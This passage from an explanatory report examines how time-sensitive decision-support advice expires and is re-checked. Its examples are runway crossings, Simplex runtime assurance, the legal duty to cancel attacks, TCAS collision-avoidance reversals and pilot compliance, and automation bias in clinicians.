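The right fallback can change while the action is under way. The rule "hold if the condition fails" is correct at the stop line but dangerous once the vehicle is on the runway. Suppose the vehicle starts at 34 s and is 15 s into its crossing when a new estimate puts the aircraft only 35 s away. If the driver continues, the vehicle clears the runway in another 10 s, with the aircraft 25 s away. That is 5 s less than the required buffer, but stopping would leave the vehicle in the aircraft's path.

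In the system Bhadane and colleagues describe, the response depends partly on whether the action can be undone. When the evidence for a decision is doubtful, the software may let a reversible action proceed under observation, but it sends an irreversible one to a person. When an earlier permission has expired, it pauses either kind of action and decides again. Pausing a payment usually does little harm, because the money stays in the account.

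#### Why doing nothing is not always safe

Engineers of aircraft and industrial machines have developed a family of methods called *runtime assurance*, in which software supervises a controller while it operates. In one of these methods, the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller runs the machine efficiently, but nobody can prove that it is always safe. When necessary, a monitor switches to a simpler backup controller that is less efficient but that engineers can verify. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still keep the machine safe, so the engineers need to know how long the backup takes to work.

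Suppose the liquid in a tank must not rise above 100 cm, and the level is rising by 2 cm per second. The backup closes the inlet valve, which takes 4 seconds. The level can rise by another 8 cm in that time, so the valve must start closing by 92 cm. If the monitor checks the level once a second, the level can rise 2 cm between checks, so the monitor should switch to the backup at 90 cm.

Suppose a decision-support system recommends reducing the inflow, but the recommendation expires before the operator accepts it. If the fallback is to keep the last setting, the tank keeps filling and, from 90 cm, passes its limit after 5 s. This fallback is safe only if the last setting stays safe until someone changes it.

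The system has to switch earlier if it hands over to a person. If the operator needs 20 s to notice the problem and start closing the valve, the level rises 40 cm in that time and 8 cm more while the valve closes, so the system has to alert the operator before the level passes 52 cm. An alert at 90 cm would still satisfy a rule that "a human takes over", but the tank would overflow before the operator could start closing the valve.

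Simplex checks the machine's current or predicted safety, whereas the Freshness-Bounded Shield checks the age of an approval. Shraga and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary but have not compared them. A system could use the shield to reject old approvals and a Simplex monitor to start the backup in time.

### When a re-check takes too long

A re-check delays the action further. In the faster-aircraft case, the controller is ready to give the order at 23 s and has until 39 s. If an automatic check takes 1 s, the order goes out at 24 s, still in time. If the system instead asks the controller to reconsider, the controller needs 5 s to notice the request and 12 s to think. The order then goes out at 40 s, and the added delay has caused an acceptable crossing to expire.

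The value of a check depends on how many bad actions it stops and how many good ones it delays for too long. Suppose 5 of every 100 recommendations have expired by the time someone is ready to act. Each expired action does 100 points of harm, and each good action that comes too late loses 10 points. A check that finds all five expired actions saves 500 points. If the delay ruins 20 of the other 95, the net gain is 300 points. If it ruins 60, the check does more harm than good, with a net loss of 100 points. (This leaves out the smaller losses from delaying actions that still succeed.)

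Automatic checks should therefore come first. The system should ask a person only when the software can't judge a change, and early enough for the person to answer. A language model can also be too slow for the final check. GPT-6 Astra typically took 2.35 s to respond in Lin and Wang's tests, which would be tolerable on the runway but would use up nearly half of the 5 s left in the tank example.

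Repeating the check brings diminishing returns. At the constant rate of 0.002 changes per second used earlier, some other event has a 6.6% chance of voiding the advice within 34 s of the observation. Re-checking just before the order, with data that are 4 s old, leaves 15 s uncovered and reduces the chance of an undetected change to 3.0%. A second check after the driver has read back the instruction leaves 9 s uncovered and reduces the chance to 1.8%. But if the second check fails, the controller has only 5 s to reach the driver by radio before the vehicle moves.

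### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

In war, checking again is part of a legal duty. Article 57(2)(b) of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I, deals with attacks that should no longer go ahead. The treaty concerns the protection of victims of international armed conflicts.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, explains the duty in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). According to the paper, attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be a military objective, or if the attack may be expected to be disproportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

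Both judgments can expire. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army temporarily takes over to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle can be a military objective only while the army uses it this way. Suppose a commander approves a strike on it at 10:00, for any time in the next hour, and the soldiers get out at 10:40. At 10:50 the approval is still within its time limit, but the vehicle may no longer be a lawful target, even though it looks the same on camera.

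A time limit alone therefore doesn't meet the duty. In the ICRC's reading, instructions given before an attack are not enough precaution on their own. The people responsible must keep collecting and analyzing information until the attack begins and, as far as feasible, while it is under way. The duty to cancel applies when a problem "becomes apparent", but commanders can't avoid it by failing to check, because they must also do everything feasible to obtain the information they need. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

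What is feasible depends partly on the weapon. Suppose a missile takes 40 s to reach its target and nobody can divert it. The last chance to cancel is at launch, so the final check has to include a forecast of where civilians may be 40 s later. If an operator can divert the missile until 5 s before impact, the forecast has to cover only those 5 s. The ICRC argues that the rules may require an attacker to use a weapon that lets a person intervene, rather than an autonomous one that doesn't, if doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians.

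#### What this asks of decision support

That position paper covers weapons that select and strike targets without further human intervention, and explicitly excludes decision-support systems. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses those systems. It states that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. They may use a system's output, but not as the only basis for a legal assessment, and they must compare it with other reasonably available information.

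If the software that recommended a target checks it again using the same camera feed, the result may be more recent, but it is not independent. The feed might show that the vehicle is still there without showing who is inside. The person doing the re-check needs other sources and enough time to consult them.

The ICRC also recommends that developers let users challenge an output and see how current the underlying data are. These recommendations are preliminary and don't bind states, but they cover what an officer needs for a re-check. An officer who sees only "target confirmed" can't tell whether the image behind it is a minute or an hour old.

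The information also has to reach the person who can stop the attack. *Decision Support System Engineering for Time Critical Targeting*, by Pedersen, Van Zandt and colleagues, describes older US military software for attacking mobile missile launchers, which were typically exposed for less than an hour and a half. One program recommended which weapon to use against which target. The recommendation went to a specialist team in the air operations center, but when the weapon was an aircraft, a controller outside that team assigned the mission. The paper advises giving this controller at least access to the team's choices. To re-check a choice, the controller would also need the facts behind it and any later changes to them.

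Speed makes all this harder, and faster decisions are one of the main reasons armed forces want such systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military can't excuse a failure to take precautions by pointing to time pressure it deliberately created. If a force halves the time between recommendation and strike, it still has to verify the target. Dorsey's *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2025) argues that attackers must exhaust the available precautions both before and during the assessment of proportionality. On that view, attackers must keep looking for ways to reduce civilian casualties even after they have estimated them.

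Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to make these judgments. Some read the rules on precautions as requiring a particular analysis, which a machine might one day do as well as a human. Even on that reading, a person or machine must do the analysis with current information and be able to stop the attack.

The ICRC also recommends preserving "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time to think carefully. The observations age during such a pause, so the final re-check should come after it, as close to the strike as the weapon allows.

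## Changing advice while a person is following it: aircraft collision avoidance

All the re-checks so far take place before the action begins. Advice can also expire partway through an action, when the person can no longer simply wait, as when a pilot is avoiding another aircraft. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which airliners have carried since the early 1990s, issues a recommendation to climb, descend or level off and keeps revising it until the other aircraft has passed.

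TCAS II is a last resort for when controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart, and it works independently of their equipment. About once a second it sends a radio signal, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply automatically, usually with their altitude. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder. According to the FAA's booklet on the system, safety studies found that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions to less than 10% of the rate without it, including a few that TCAS itself would cause.

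### One encounter from start to finish

TCAS measures danger mainly in time:

time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

It calculates a similar time for the difference in altitude. When the aircraft are close enough in both respects, it issues a *traffic advisory*, which warns the crew to look for the other aircraft. If they keep converging, it issues a *resolution advisory*, which recommends a vertical maneuver. The limits depend on altitude, and these are three of the bands in the booklet:

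| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft |

Longer time limits would give pilots more time but also cause more unnecessary alerts. Two aircraft that converge very slowly can get dangerously close while the calculated time is still long, so TCAS also applies fixed distance limits.

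In a hypothetical encounter, an airliner is flying level at 8,000 ft. Another aircraft, with a transponder but no TCAS, is flying level 200 ft below it. The two are closing at 360 knots, or a tenth of a nautical mile per second. When they are about 4 nautical miles apart, the airliner's crew hears "Traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to maneuver, but they must not leave their assigned altitude because of this warning alone.

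About 15 s later, the aircraft are 2.5 nautical miles apart and TCAS has to choose a direction. It projects the effect of a climb and of a descent, and gives priority to a direction that provides the required 350 ft of vertical separation without crossing the other aircraft's altitude. Here a climb does so, and TCAS issues "Climb, climb". It also selects the mildest maneuver that provides enough separation.

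The TCAS projection allows for the pilot's delay. It allows up to 5 s for the pilot to start the maneuver, then 3.1 s of upward acceleration at 0.25 g to reach a climb rate of 1,500 ft/min. A pilot who responds exactly this way has climbed about 460 ft by the closest approach, 25 s after the advisory, which puts the two aircraft about 660 ft apart.

That is more than the airliner needs. TCAS recalculates every second, and after about 12.5 s the aircraft are already 350 ft apart. It then *weakens* the advisory to "Level off, level off", because an airliner that keeps climbing may get in the way of other traffic. Once the aircraft have passed and are moving apart, TCAS withdraws the advisory, in the sense used earlier, by announcing "Clear of conflict", and the crew returns to the assigned altitude.

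Now suppose the other aircraft starts climbing at the same time and rate as the airliner, so the gap stays at 200 ft. The airliner's climb is in the right direction but too weak, so TCAS *strengthens* the advisory to "Increase climb, increase climb". TCAS is designed for pilots to respond to later advisories like this one within 2.5 s, with a sharper acceleration of 0.35 g and a climb of 2,500 ft/min. If the new advisory comes 15 s before the closest approach, the aircraft pass about 395 ft apart.

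Advice can also become unacceptable when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. If an aircraft following a "Descend" advisory passes below 1,100 ft above the ground, TCAS changes the advice to "do not climb". Below about 1,000 ft, it issues no resolution advisories.

An aircraft climbing fast toward an altitude 1,000 ft below another in level flight will probably level off there, as its controller instructed. TCAS can delay the advisory to the level aircraft by up to 5 s to see whether that happens. The delay avoids some unnecessary maneuvers but leaves the pilot less time to respond if the other aircraft keeps climbing.

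### How two systems agree

If both aircraft have TCAS, one has to go up and the other down. The first to detect the threat chooses a direction and sends the other a message that rules out the same choice. The messages repeat every second while the advisory lasts. Occasionally both systems pick the same direction at the same moment. The aircraft with the higher transponder address then changes its choice.

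This exchange coordinates the advice but doesn't ensure that both crews follow it. If one crew ignores its advisory, the other is following advice based on a false assumption about where the first aircraft will go.

### Why a reversal is necessary and risky

A *reversal* replaces a climb with a descent, or a descent with a climb. It is the most drastic change TCAS can make, and sometimes the most effective. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and both are climbing at 1,500 ft/min. One crew is following a "Climb" advisory, while the other is ignoring its advisory to descend. If nothing changes, they will meet. The table shows how far apart they would pass if TCAS told the first crew to climb faster or to reverse, assuming that crew makes the response expected for later advisories and the second aircraft keeps climbing at 1,500 ft/min.

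| Time left when the new advice is issued | Climb at 2,500 ft/min | Descend at 1,500 ft/min |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 196 ft | 514 ft |
| 8 s | 79 ft | 164 ft |
| 5 s | 29 ft | 35 ft |

Engineers usually define a near mid-air collision as passing within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally. With 8 s left, the reversal avoids one but the faster climb doesn't, and with 5 s left, neither does. The aircraft keeps climbing for almost 5 s after the reversal, because the pilot needs 2.5 s to react and the aircraft must then lose its upward speed.

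A reversal is dangerous if the second crew was merely slow to respond and starts descending just as the first crew reverses. Both aircraft then descend, and the reversal has removed the separation that the original advice would have produced. TCAS has to distinguish a late response from noncompliance using a few seconds of altitude reports. In an encounter between two aircraft with TCAS, it may reverse its advice only once in response to a change in their movements.

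Pilots are also reluctant to follow advice that contradicts what they are already doing. The FAA reports that pilots did not follow most first advisories that reversed their climb or descent. Since version 7.0 of its software, TCAS has begun by telling crews to limit their vertical speed when two well-separated aircraft are climbing and descending toward each other. The crews probably intend to do this anyway, and TCAS strengthens the advice if they don't respond.

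### Japan in 2001 and Überlingen in 2002

In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft were converging over Japan when a controller confused them and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS advised that crew to climb and the other crew to descend. The first crew kept descending, the second descended as advised, and the aircraft narrowly missed each other.

A similar conflict ended in a collision on 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the crew of a Tupolev passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, TCAS advised them to climb and advised the crew of a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

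In each case, one crew had two contradictory recommendations, and the controller did not know about the second. According to the FAA, most controllers still can't see that TCAS has issued an advisory unless the pilot reports it. Under FAA guidance, pilots now follow the resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, and a controller who hears about an advisory must not issue instructions against it. The two exceptions are when the maneuver would endanger the flight and when the crew can see the other aircraft and be sure of avoiding it.

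A rule like this keeps crews from creating the problem, but it doesn't help an aircraft when the other crew breaks the rule. TCAS must then reverse its advisory in time. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar argue in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* that a timely reversal might have prevented both events.

### The flaw in version 7

Version 6.04a of TCAS could reverse its advice only when the other aircraft had no TCAS. Version 7 added reversals between two equipped aircraft, but the new rules often failed when a reversal was needed.

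Version 7 kept the original direction for as long as it projected that this direction would resolve the conflict. The projection assumed that the pilot of its own aircraft would follow the advisory. If a crew told to climb was descending instead, TCAS calculated whether starting to climb now would still resolve the conflict, and often it would. This check was repeated every second but took no account of what the crew was doing, so the same advice could keep passing.

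A second rule caused trouble when the two aircraft were at almost the same altitude. Version 7 could reverse its advice only if the aircraft had a minimum vertical separation. Two aircraft descending side by side at the same altitude did not meet that minimum, although they most needed a reversal.

Zeitlin and colleagues describe CP112E, a correction that European analysts proposed and that became part of TCAS version 7.1. TCAS now monitors its own aircraft's vertical speed. If the crew isn't complying, TCAS projects the aircraft's actual movement instead of the movement that compliance would produce. This makes it more likely to choose the direction the aircraft is already going and to send the other aircraft the opposite way. CP112E also relaxes the minimum separation.

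By 2006, monitoring programs had found 12 encounters involving this flaw, eight of them in Europe. The estimate of how often they occurred is based on only two encounters, which one large airline recorded in 14 months and about 423,000 flight hours, a rate of 4.7 per million hours. The researchers estimated that each encounter had a 0.46% chance of ending in a collision. At those rates, Europe's 12.5 million flight hours a year would lead to about one collision every four years.

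Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 17 per million hours, which corresponds to a range from one collision in 30 years to almost one a year. Even the low end was a reason to fix the problem, since it needed only a software change.

### What the simulations found

Several teams tested CP112E on millions of simulated encounters. They compared versions by *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 10% means that TCAS prevents nine in ten near mid-air collisions. The table gives results for encounters in which both aircraft have TCAS but only one crew responds.

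| Team and traffic model | Version 7 | With CP112E on both aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, US traffic | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Lincoln Laboratory, European traffic | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| Lincoln Laboratory, ICAO model | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| European team, European traffic | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| European team, ICAO model | 11.0% | 7.0% |

The change reduced the risk in every row, but the absolute values depend heavily on how each team set up its simulation. Two teams that used the ICAO model got 42.2% and 11.0% for the same version of TCAS. The figures are good evidence that CP112E helps, but they are poor estimates of the actual risk in flight.

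The crews' behavior affects the risk much more than the software change does. When both crews respond as expected, Lincoln Laboratory's risk ratio for European traffic is 2.0% with either version. When one crew doesn't respond, it rises to 23.1%, and CP112E lowers that by only about 3 percentage points. In the same laboratory's simulations, TCAS caused about 100 times as many near-collisions when both crews responded slowly as when both responded promptly.

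In encounters that the researchers designed to trigger the flaw, CP112E cut near-collisions by 46%. In the lowest altitude band, where the resolution advisory comes 15–20 s before the closest approach, the reduction was only 24%, because TCAS has little time to detect that a crew isn't complying. When crews responded slowly, the overall reduction fell to about 10%.

#### When slow compliance looks like refusal

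CP112E has to infer from the aircraft's movement whether the pilot is following the advice, and is sometimes wrong. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) examined about 8.4 million encounters in which the other aircraft's maneuvers were timed to be as difficult as possible for TCAS. The table shows how many outcomes changed between version 7 and version 7.1.

| Encounter | Near-collisions that version 7.1 avoided | Near-collisions that it added |
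|---|---|---|
| Both have TCAS, one crew ignores it | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both have TCAS, both crews comply | 0 | 23 |

The last row shows the drawback of the correction. In most of those 23 encounters, an aircraft was climbing or descending at about 5,000 ft/min when TCAS issued an advisory to go the other way. Even a perfect pilot needs time to stop a climb or descent that fast. Because of this delay and the usual lag in tracking altitude, the two aircraft appeared to be moving in the same direction, and TCAS issued an unnecessary reversal. In 21 of the 23 cases, both aircraft reported their altitude only to the nearest 100 ft, a combination that Chludzinski expects to be rare with this version.

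Because the test deliberately provokes failures, the ratio of 648 to 40 doesn't predict how many collisions version 7.1 will prevent. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often pilots comply. Zeitlin and colleagues report that version 7 would be safer only if crews followed more than about 99% of advisories. Below that rate, the risk with version 7 was up to about seven times the risk with CP112E.

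Version 7.1 also replaced the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which was meant to make pilots climb or descend more slowly. Some pilots had done the opposite and climbed or descended faster. The new instruction is to level off, even when a smaller change would be enough. Chludzinski attributes 60 avoided near-collisions and 17 new ones to this change. The new instruction helps partly because it is easier to detect when a crew ignores an instruction to level off than when it ignores a vague request, so TCAS can reverse its advice sooner.

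### How often pilots follow the advice

Simulations need an assumption about pilot compliance, which can be based on radar recordings. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study from the European air traffic organization EUROCONTROL, used a year of recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. They covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 first resolution advisories, so a typical pilot sees very few of them.

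The researchers could assess 1,032 of the 1,176 advisories that lasted at least 8 s. They compared each aircraft's vertical speed 8 s after the advisory with the speed the advisory required. By this test, which they call Method A, pilots followed 38% of advisories correctly, responded too weakly to 24% and too strongly to 5%, and flew in the opposite direction after 34%.

The last figure doesn't show that 34% of advisories led to a maneuver in the opposite direction, because Method A measures only the aircraft's direction after 8 s, regardless of what it was doing before. The figure still caused alarm, and IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federations of controllers and pilots, repeats the mistaken claim.

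Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 ft/min when TCAS issues an advisory to level off. The pilot takes the permitted 5 s to react and then slows the climb at the expected rate, as TCAS assumes. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 ft/min. Method A can therefore count the response as opposite, even though the aircraft would have leveled off by 12 s.

The results for 12 s fit this explanation. They cover only the advisories that lasted that long.

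| First advisory | Followed at 8 s | Followed at 12 s | Opposite at 8 s | Opposite at 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 21% | 18% | 16% |
| Descend | 25% | 31% | 6% | 6% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 42% | 68% | 41% | 15% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 44% | 58% | 43% | 22% |
| All assessed | 38% | 55% | 34% | 17% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from advisories to level off. Pilots who received a TCAS advisory to climb did no better at 12 s than at 8 s.

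Michalski and Drozdowski then devised a second test, Method B, which allows for the reaction time, the expected acceleration and the aircraft's speed when the advisory began. At 8 s it classes 55% of responses as following the advisory and only 1% as opposite. Another 40% were too weak or absent. (This total leaves out 135 level-off advisories that ended before 16 s. Adding them from the study's own breakdown leaves both percentages unchanged.)

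So pilots rarely fly the wrong way, but they often respond weakly, especially to the most urgent advice. Even by Method B, pilots were following only 30% of "Climb" advisories and 34% of "Descend" advisories after 8 s. Crews in level flight responded worst. Of the 38 that received a TCAS advisory to climb or descend, two were following it after 8 s and 24 had not responded at all.

The study did not examine why pilots failed to respond. The FAA says most failures happen because pilots can see the other aircraft or are landing on parallel runways. That may explain some of them, but compliance was also poor at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to spot other aircraft in time. The radar also updated only every 4 s, so the start of each advisory is uncertain by up to 4 s, half of the 8 s that the test allows.

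Few of these encounters came close to a collision. Among those that did, the aircraft generally stayed farther apart when the crew complied. After "Descend" advisories, the average vertical separation was 407 ft when the crew followed the advice, 295 ft when they responded too weakly and 60 ft when they maneuvered in the opposite direction. These averages come from 4, 12 and 2 encounters respectively, so they are mainly illustrative.

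### What happens when the advice changes

Only 169 of the first advisories in the radar study led to a second one that lasted long enough to assess. Pilots might do worse with second advisories because they have just started one maneuver and now have to change it. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, a repost of a press report, supports this. It cites EUROCONTROL's Tzvetomir Blajev as saying that pilots responded improperly to 36% of follow-up alerts, compared with about 25% of alerts overall.

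The radar study doesn't show such a rise. By Method A, pilots correctly followed 48% of second advisories, compared with 38% of first ones. They responded too strongly to 38% of the second advisories, too weakly to 9%, and flew in the opposite direction on 5%. The press figure comes from about 800 incidents in one year and may use a different definition, so the two sets of numbers don't show whether changing the advice makes compliance better or worse.

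The type of change matters more than the average. About four in five of the second TCAS advisories weakened the first, instructing pilots to stop climbing or descending because they had enough separation. In almost half of these cases, pilots carried on climbing or descending anyway. The FAA found the same habit in simulators, where pilots often didn't notice that the advice had weakened, and many preferred to wait for "Clear of conflict" before turning back. Carrying on can bring the plane close to a second aircraft, though it feels safe to a pilot who has just avoided the first.

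When the second advisory required a stronger maneuver or a change of direction, more than half of the responses were too weak or in the wrong direction. This is the more worrying result, because TCAS issues such advisories when the first maneuver isn't working. But it is based on about 30 cases, only five of which were reversals. Pilots followed two of the reversals, overdid one, responded too weakly to one and flew one the wrong way. Five cases, even from nine million flight hours, show almost nothing about how pilots handle reversals.

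### Calculating the advice instead of writing rules

Engineers wrote TCAS's rules by hand, and Chludzinski notes that a rule that solves one type of encounter often worsens another. ACAS X, a family of successor systems, replaces most of these rules with a table that a computer works out in advance.

Its designers start with a model of what may happen in the next second, including how the other aircraft may move and whether the pilot will respond. They also give each undesirable event a cost. A near-collision has by far the highest, but alerts, stronger alerts and reversals have costs too. The computer then works backward from the closest approach and finds the cheapest advisory for each situation:

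expected cost = cost of issuing the advisory now + average cost of what may follow

In an invented example, the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a near-collision and 50 points to a reversal. If keeping the present advice leaves a 2% chance of a near-collision and reversing it would reduce that to 1%, the expected penalty is 200 points for keeping the advice and 50 + 100 = 150 points for reversing it, so the system reverses it. If the chance with the present advice is only 1.3%, the expected penalty for keeping it is 130 points, which is less than 150, so the system keeps it. A reversal has to lower the risk by at least half a percentage point to make up for its own penalty.

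This handles uncertainty about the other crew better than a fixed rule, because the system can weigh the possibility that they are late against the possibility that they won't comply. It still needs good data on pilots. If the model assumed that everyone responds within 5 s, the table would favor maneuvers that work only when pilots respond that quickly, which is close to the mistake in version 7.

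### What other systems can borrow

The lesson from version 7 applies to any system that keeps checking its advice while a person follows it. Each check has to start from what the person is actually doing. On the runway, a system might assume that the vehicle set off at 34 s and will be clear at 59 s. If the driver hesitated until 50 s, the vehicle won't be clear until 75 s. A new estimate of the aircraft's arrival may then leave enough time for the assumed crossing but not for the real one.

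Designers can also work out beforehand when a reversal stops being useful. Suppose the vehicle takes 25 s to cross the runway, the driver needs 5 s to react to a message to turn back, and the vehicle could then stop instantly and reverse as fast as it drives forward. If the message arrives 5 s into the crossing, the vehicle would be off the runway in 15 s if it turned back and in 20 s if it continued. At 10 s, turning back would take 20 s and continuing 15 s. The two times are equal at 7.5 s, and a later message would keep the vehicle on the runway longer. Real vehicles stop and reverse more slowly, so the true limit is earlier.

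Other features of TCAS are harder to copy. It has one task, a handful of possible maneuvers and one measure of whether its advice is working, the vertical separation. It gets new measurements every second and can detect the effect of a climb within a few seconds. A doctor treating sepsis has many possible treatments and may wait hours to learn whether the first one is helping. Once a patient has received a drug, a decision support system can't reverse that recommendation by issuing the opposite one.

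Aircraft also carry equipment that stops two crews from getting the same advice, though it is not always working. Michalski and Drozdowski found that, over 14 days of European airline traffic, 0.6% of flights spent at least five minutes with resolution advisories switched off, and TCAS was reported as not working on another 1.4%. Two hospital departments that use separate software usually have nothing linking their systems, and one system may recommend a treatment that makes the other's recommendation unsafe.

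Requiring pilots to follow TCAS advisories makes sense because there is no time to discuss them and the other crew's safety depends on compliance. Clinicians and plant operators are supposed to use their own judgment, and they often have information that the computer lacks, so a system that advises them can't assume they will comply. It needs to estimate how likely they are to act and how soon, and detect when they have decided to do something else.

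## How operators come to rely on advice that can expire

How soon people act on advice depends partly on how earlier advice turned out. Operators can err by acting on a recommendation after it expires, or by ignoring or postponing it while it is still valid. On the runway, acting on expired advice can put a vehicle in front of an aircraft. Postponing valid advice keeps the vehicle at the stop line while the advice gets older, so a controller who hesitates and then goes ahead can make both mistakes with one recommendation.

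### How the two errors feed each other

An ordinary crossing starts at 34 s, which is 31 s before the advice expires. Suppose that in 100 crossings, a 15 s interruption delays 20 vehicles and a 35 s interruption delays another ten. The 20 start at 49 s, while the advice is still valid, but the ten start at 69 s, after it has expired. The controller sees that ten of the 100 crossings the system recommended were too tight, which is also what they would see if the advice had been bad.

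The controller becomes wary and spends an extra 20 s going over the reasons for each recommendation. Ordinary crossings now start at 54 s. The 15 s interruption pushes the start to 69 s and the 35 s one pushes it to 89 s, so 30 crossings are too late instead of ten. The software hasn't changed, but it seems three times as unreliable, and the controller has even more reason to be careful. (This assumes that the extra checking doesn't reveal that time has run out.)

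Trust can also reinforce itself. When a controller thinks for 2 s instead of 12, the vehicle starts an ordinary crossing at 24 s, and even after a 35 s interruption it starts at 59 s. No advice expires, so the controller trusts the system more with each crossing and gets out of the habit of checking. If an aircraft then flies faster than expected and the latest acceptable start falls to 50 s, a vehicle delayed by the same interruption starts 9 s too late.

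### Calibrated trust and automation bias

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from *reliance*, which is behavior. An operator may trust a machine and still not have time to use it, so a late response is poor evidence of distrust. For example, an air traffic controller may fully trust the advice but respond late because they are talking to a pilot.

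Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Operators overtrust a machine when they trust it more than its abilities warrant, and distrust it when they trust it less. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

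Trust in advice that can expire needs to be calibrated at each moment, not only on average. Lee and See also consider *temporal specificity*, how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in a machine's abilities. With the rate of 0.002 changes per second used earlier, the runway advice has a 98% chance of still holding at 10 s and no chance at 70 s. A controller who knows that 90 of the last 100 crossings went well might trust every recommendation at 90%. That matches the long-run record, but it is too low at 10 s and much too high at 70 s.

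*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output without giving enough weight to other evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes two forms in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because nothing prompted them. The FDA adds that urgency makes the bias worse, because people don't have time to consider other information.

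Acting on expired advice is an error of commission. Withdrawal notices can also lead to errors of omission, because an operator who is used to receiving them may treat silence as confirmation that the advice still holds. If a notice gets lost, or the system never detects the change, the operator goes ahead with the expired advice.

### Nurses who received misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods measured how strongly wrong predictions affect people with clinical training. In their experiment, described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten patients and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, it also showed an AI prediction of the chance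 of an emergency, AI notes pointing out relevant data, both or neither. The patients were historical cases, according to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), so the researchers knew what had happened to them.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

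A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measure the change in concern as a percentage of the gap between emergency and non-emergency patients' ratings when participants had no AI. If participants without AI give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and non-emergency patients a 4, the gap is 3 points. A 100% loss would then lower an emergency patient's rating from 7 to 4, the same as a non-emergency patient's, and a 120% loss would lower it to 3.4.

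Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. Participants also didn't reliably recognize which predictions were wrong, even though the patient's data were on the same screen. Morey and colleagues think this happened because the prediction changed how participants assessed the patient, not because participants made too little effort or deliberately left the decision to the AI.

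They also warn against judging such systems by their average effect. Suppose good predictions improve performance by 60% and misleading ones worsen it by 108%. If a third of the predictions were misleading, the average effect would still be +4%, even though a third of the patients would receive much worse assessments than they would have without AI.

These predictions were wrong from the start for the data on the screen. They did not expire, because the cases stayed the same while participants looked at them. Someone with old advice may at least know that time has passed. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that people will notice the conflict if a system simply shows fresh data beside an old recommendation.

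Experience offers only a little protection against following wrong advice. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which an AI system gave radiologists incorrect assessments of some mammograms. On those scans, accuracy fell from about 80% to 22% for radiologists with little or moderate experience, and to 45% for very experienced ones.

### Pilots choosing where to land

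Giving people a finished recommendation may itself encourage them to overlook what it leaves out. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared this kind of support with an alternative. They asked 32 airline pilots to choose an airport when a simulated flight could not continue as planned. Each group of eight pilots used one of four versions of a tablet display:

- The basic version showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with weather, runways, fuel and flying time.
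- The recommendation version also ranked the airports during an emergency and recommended up to three.
- The continuous version highlighted possible problems at airports throughout the flight, but never recommended one.
- The combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

All the pilots handled the same three situations in the same order. An engine failed after departure from Geneva, a passenger had a suspected heart attack between Tenerife and Munich, and Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the flight was due to land there.

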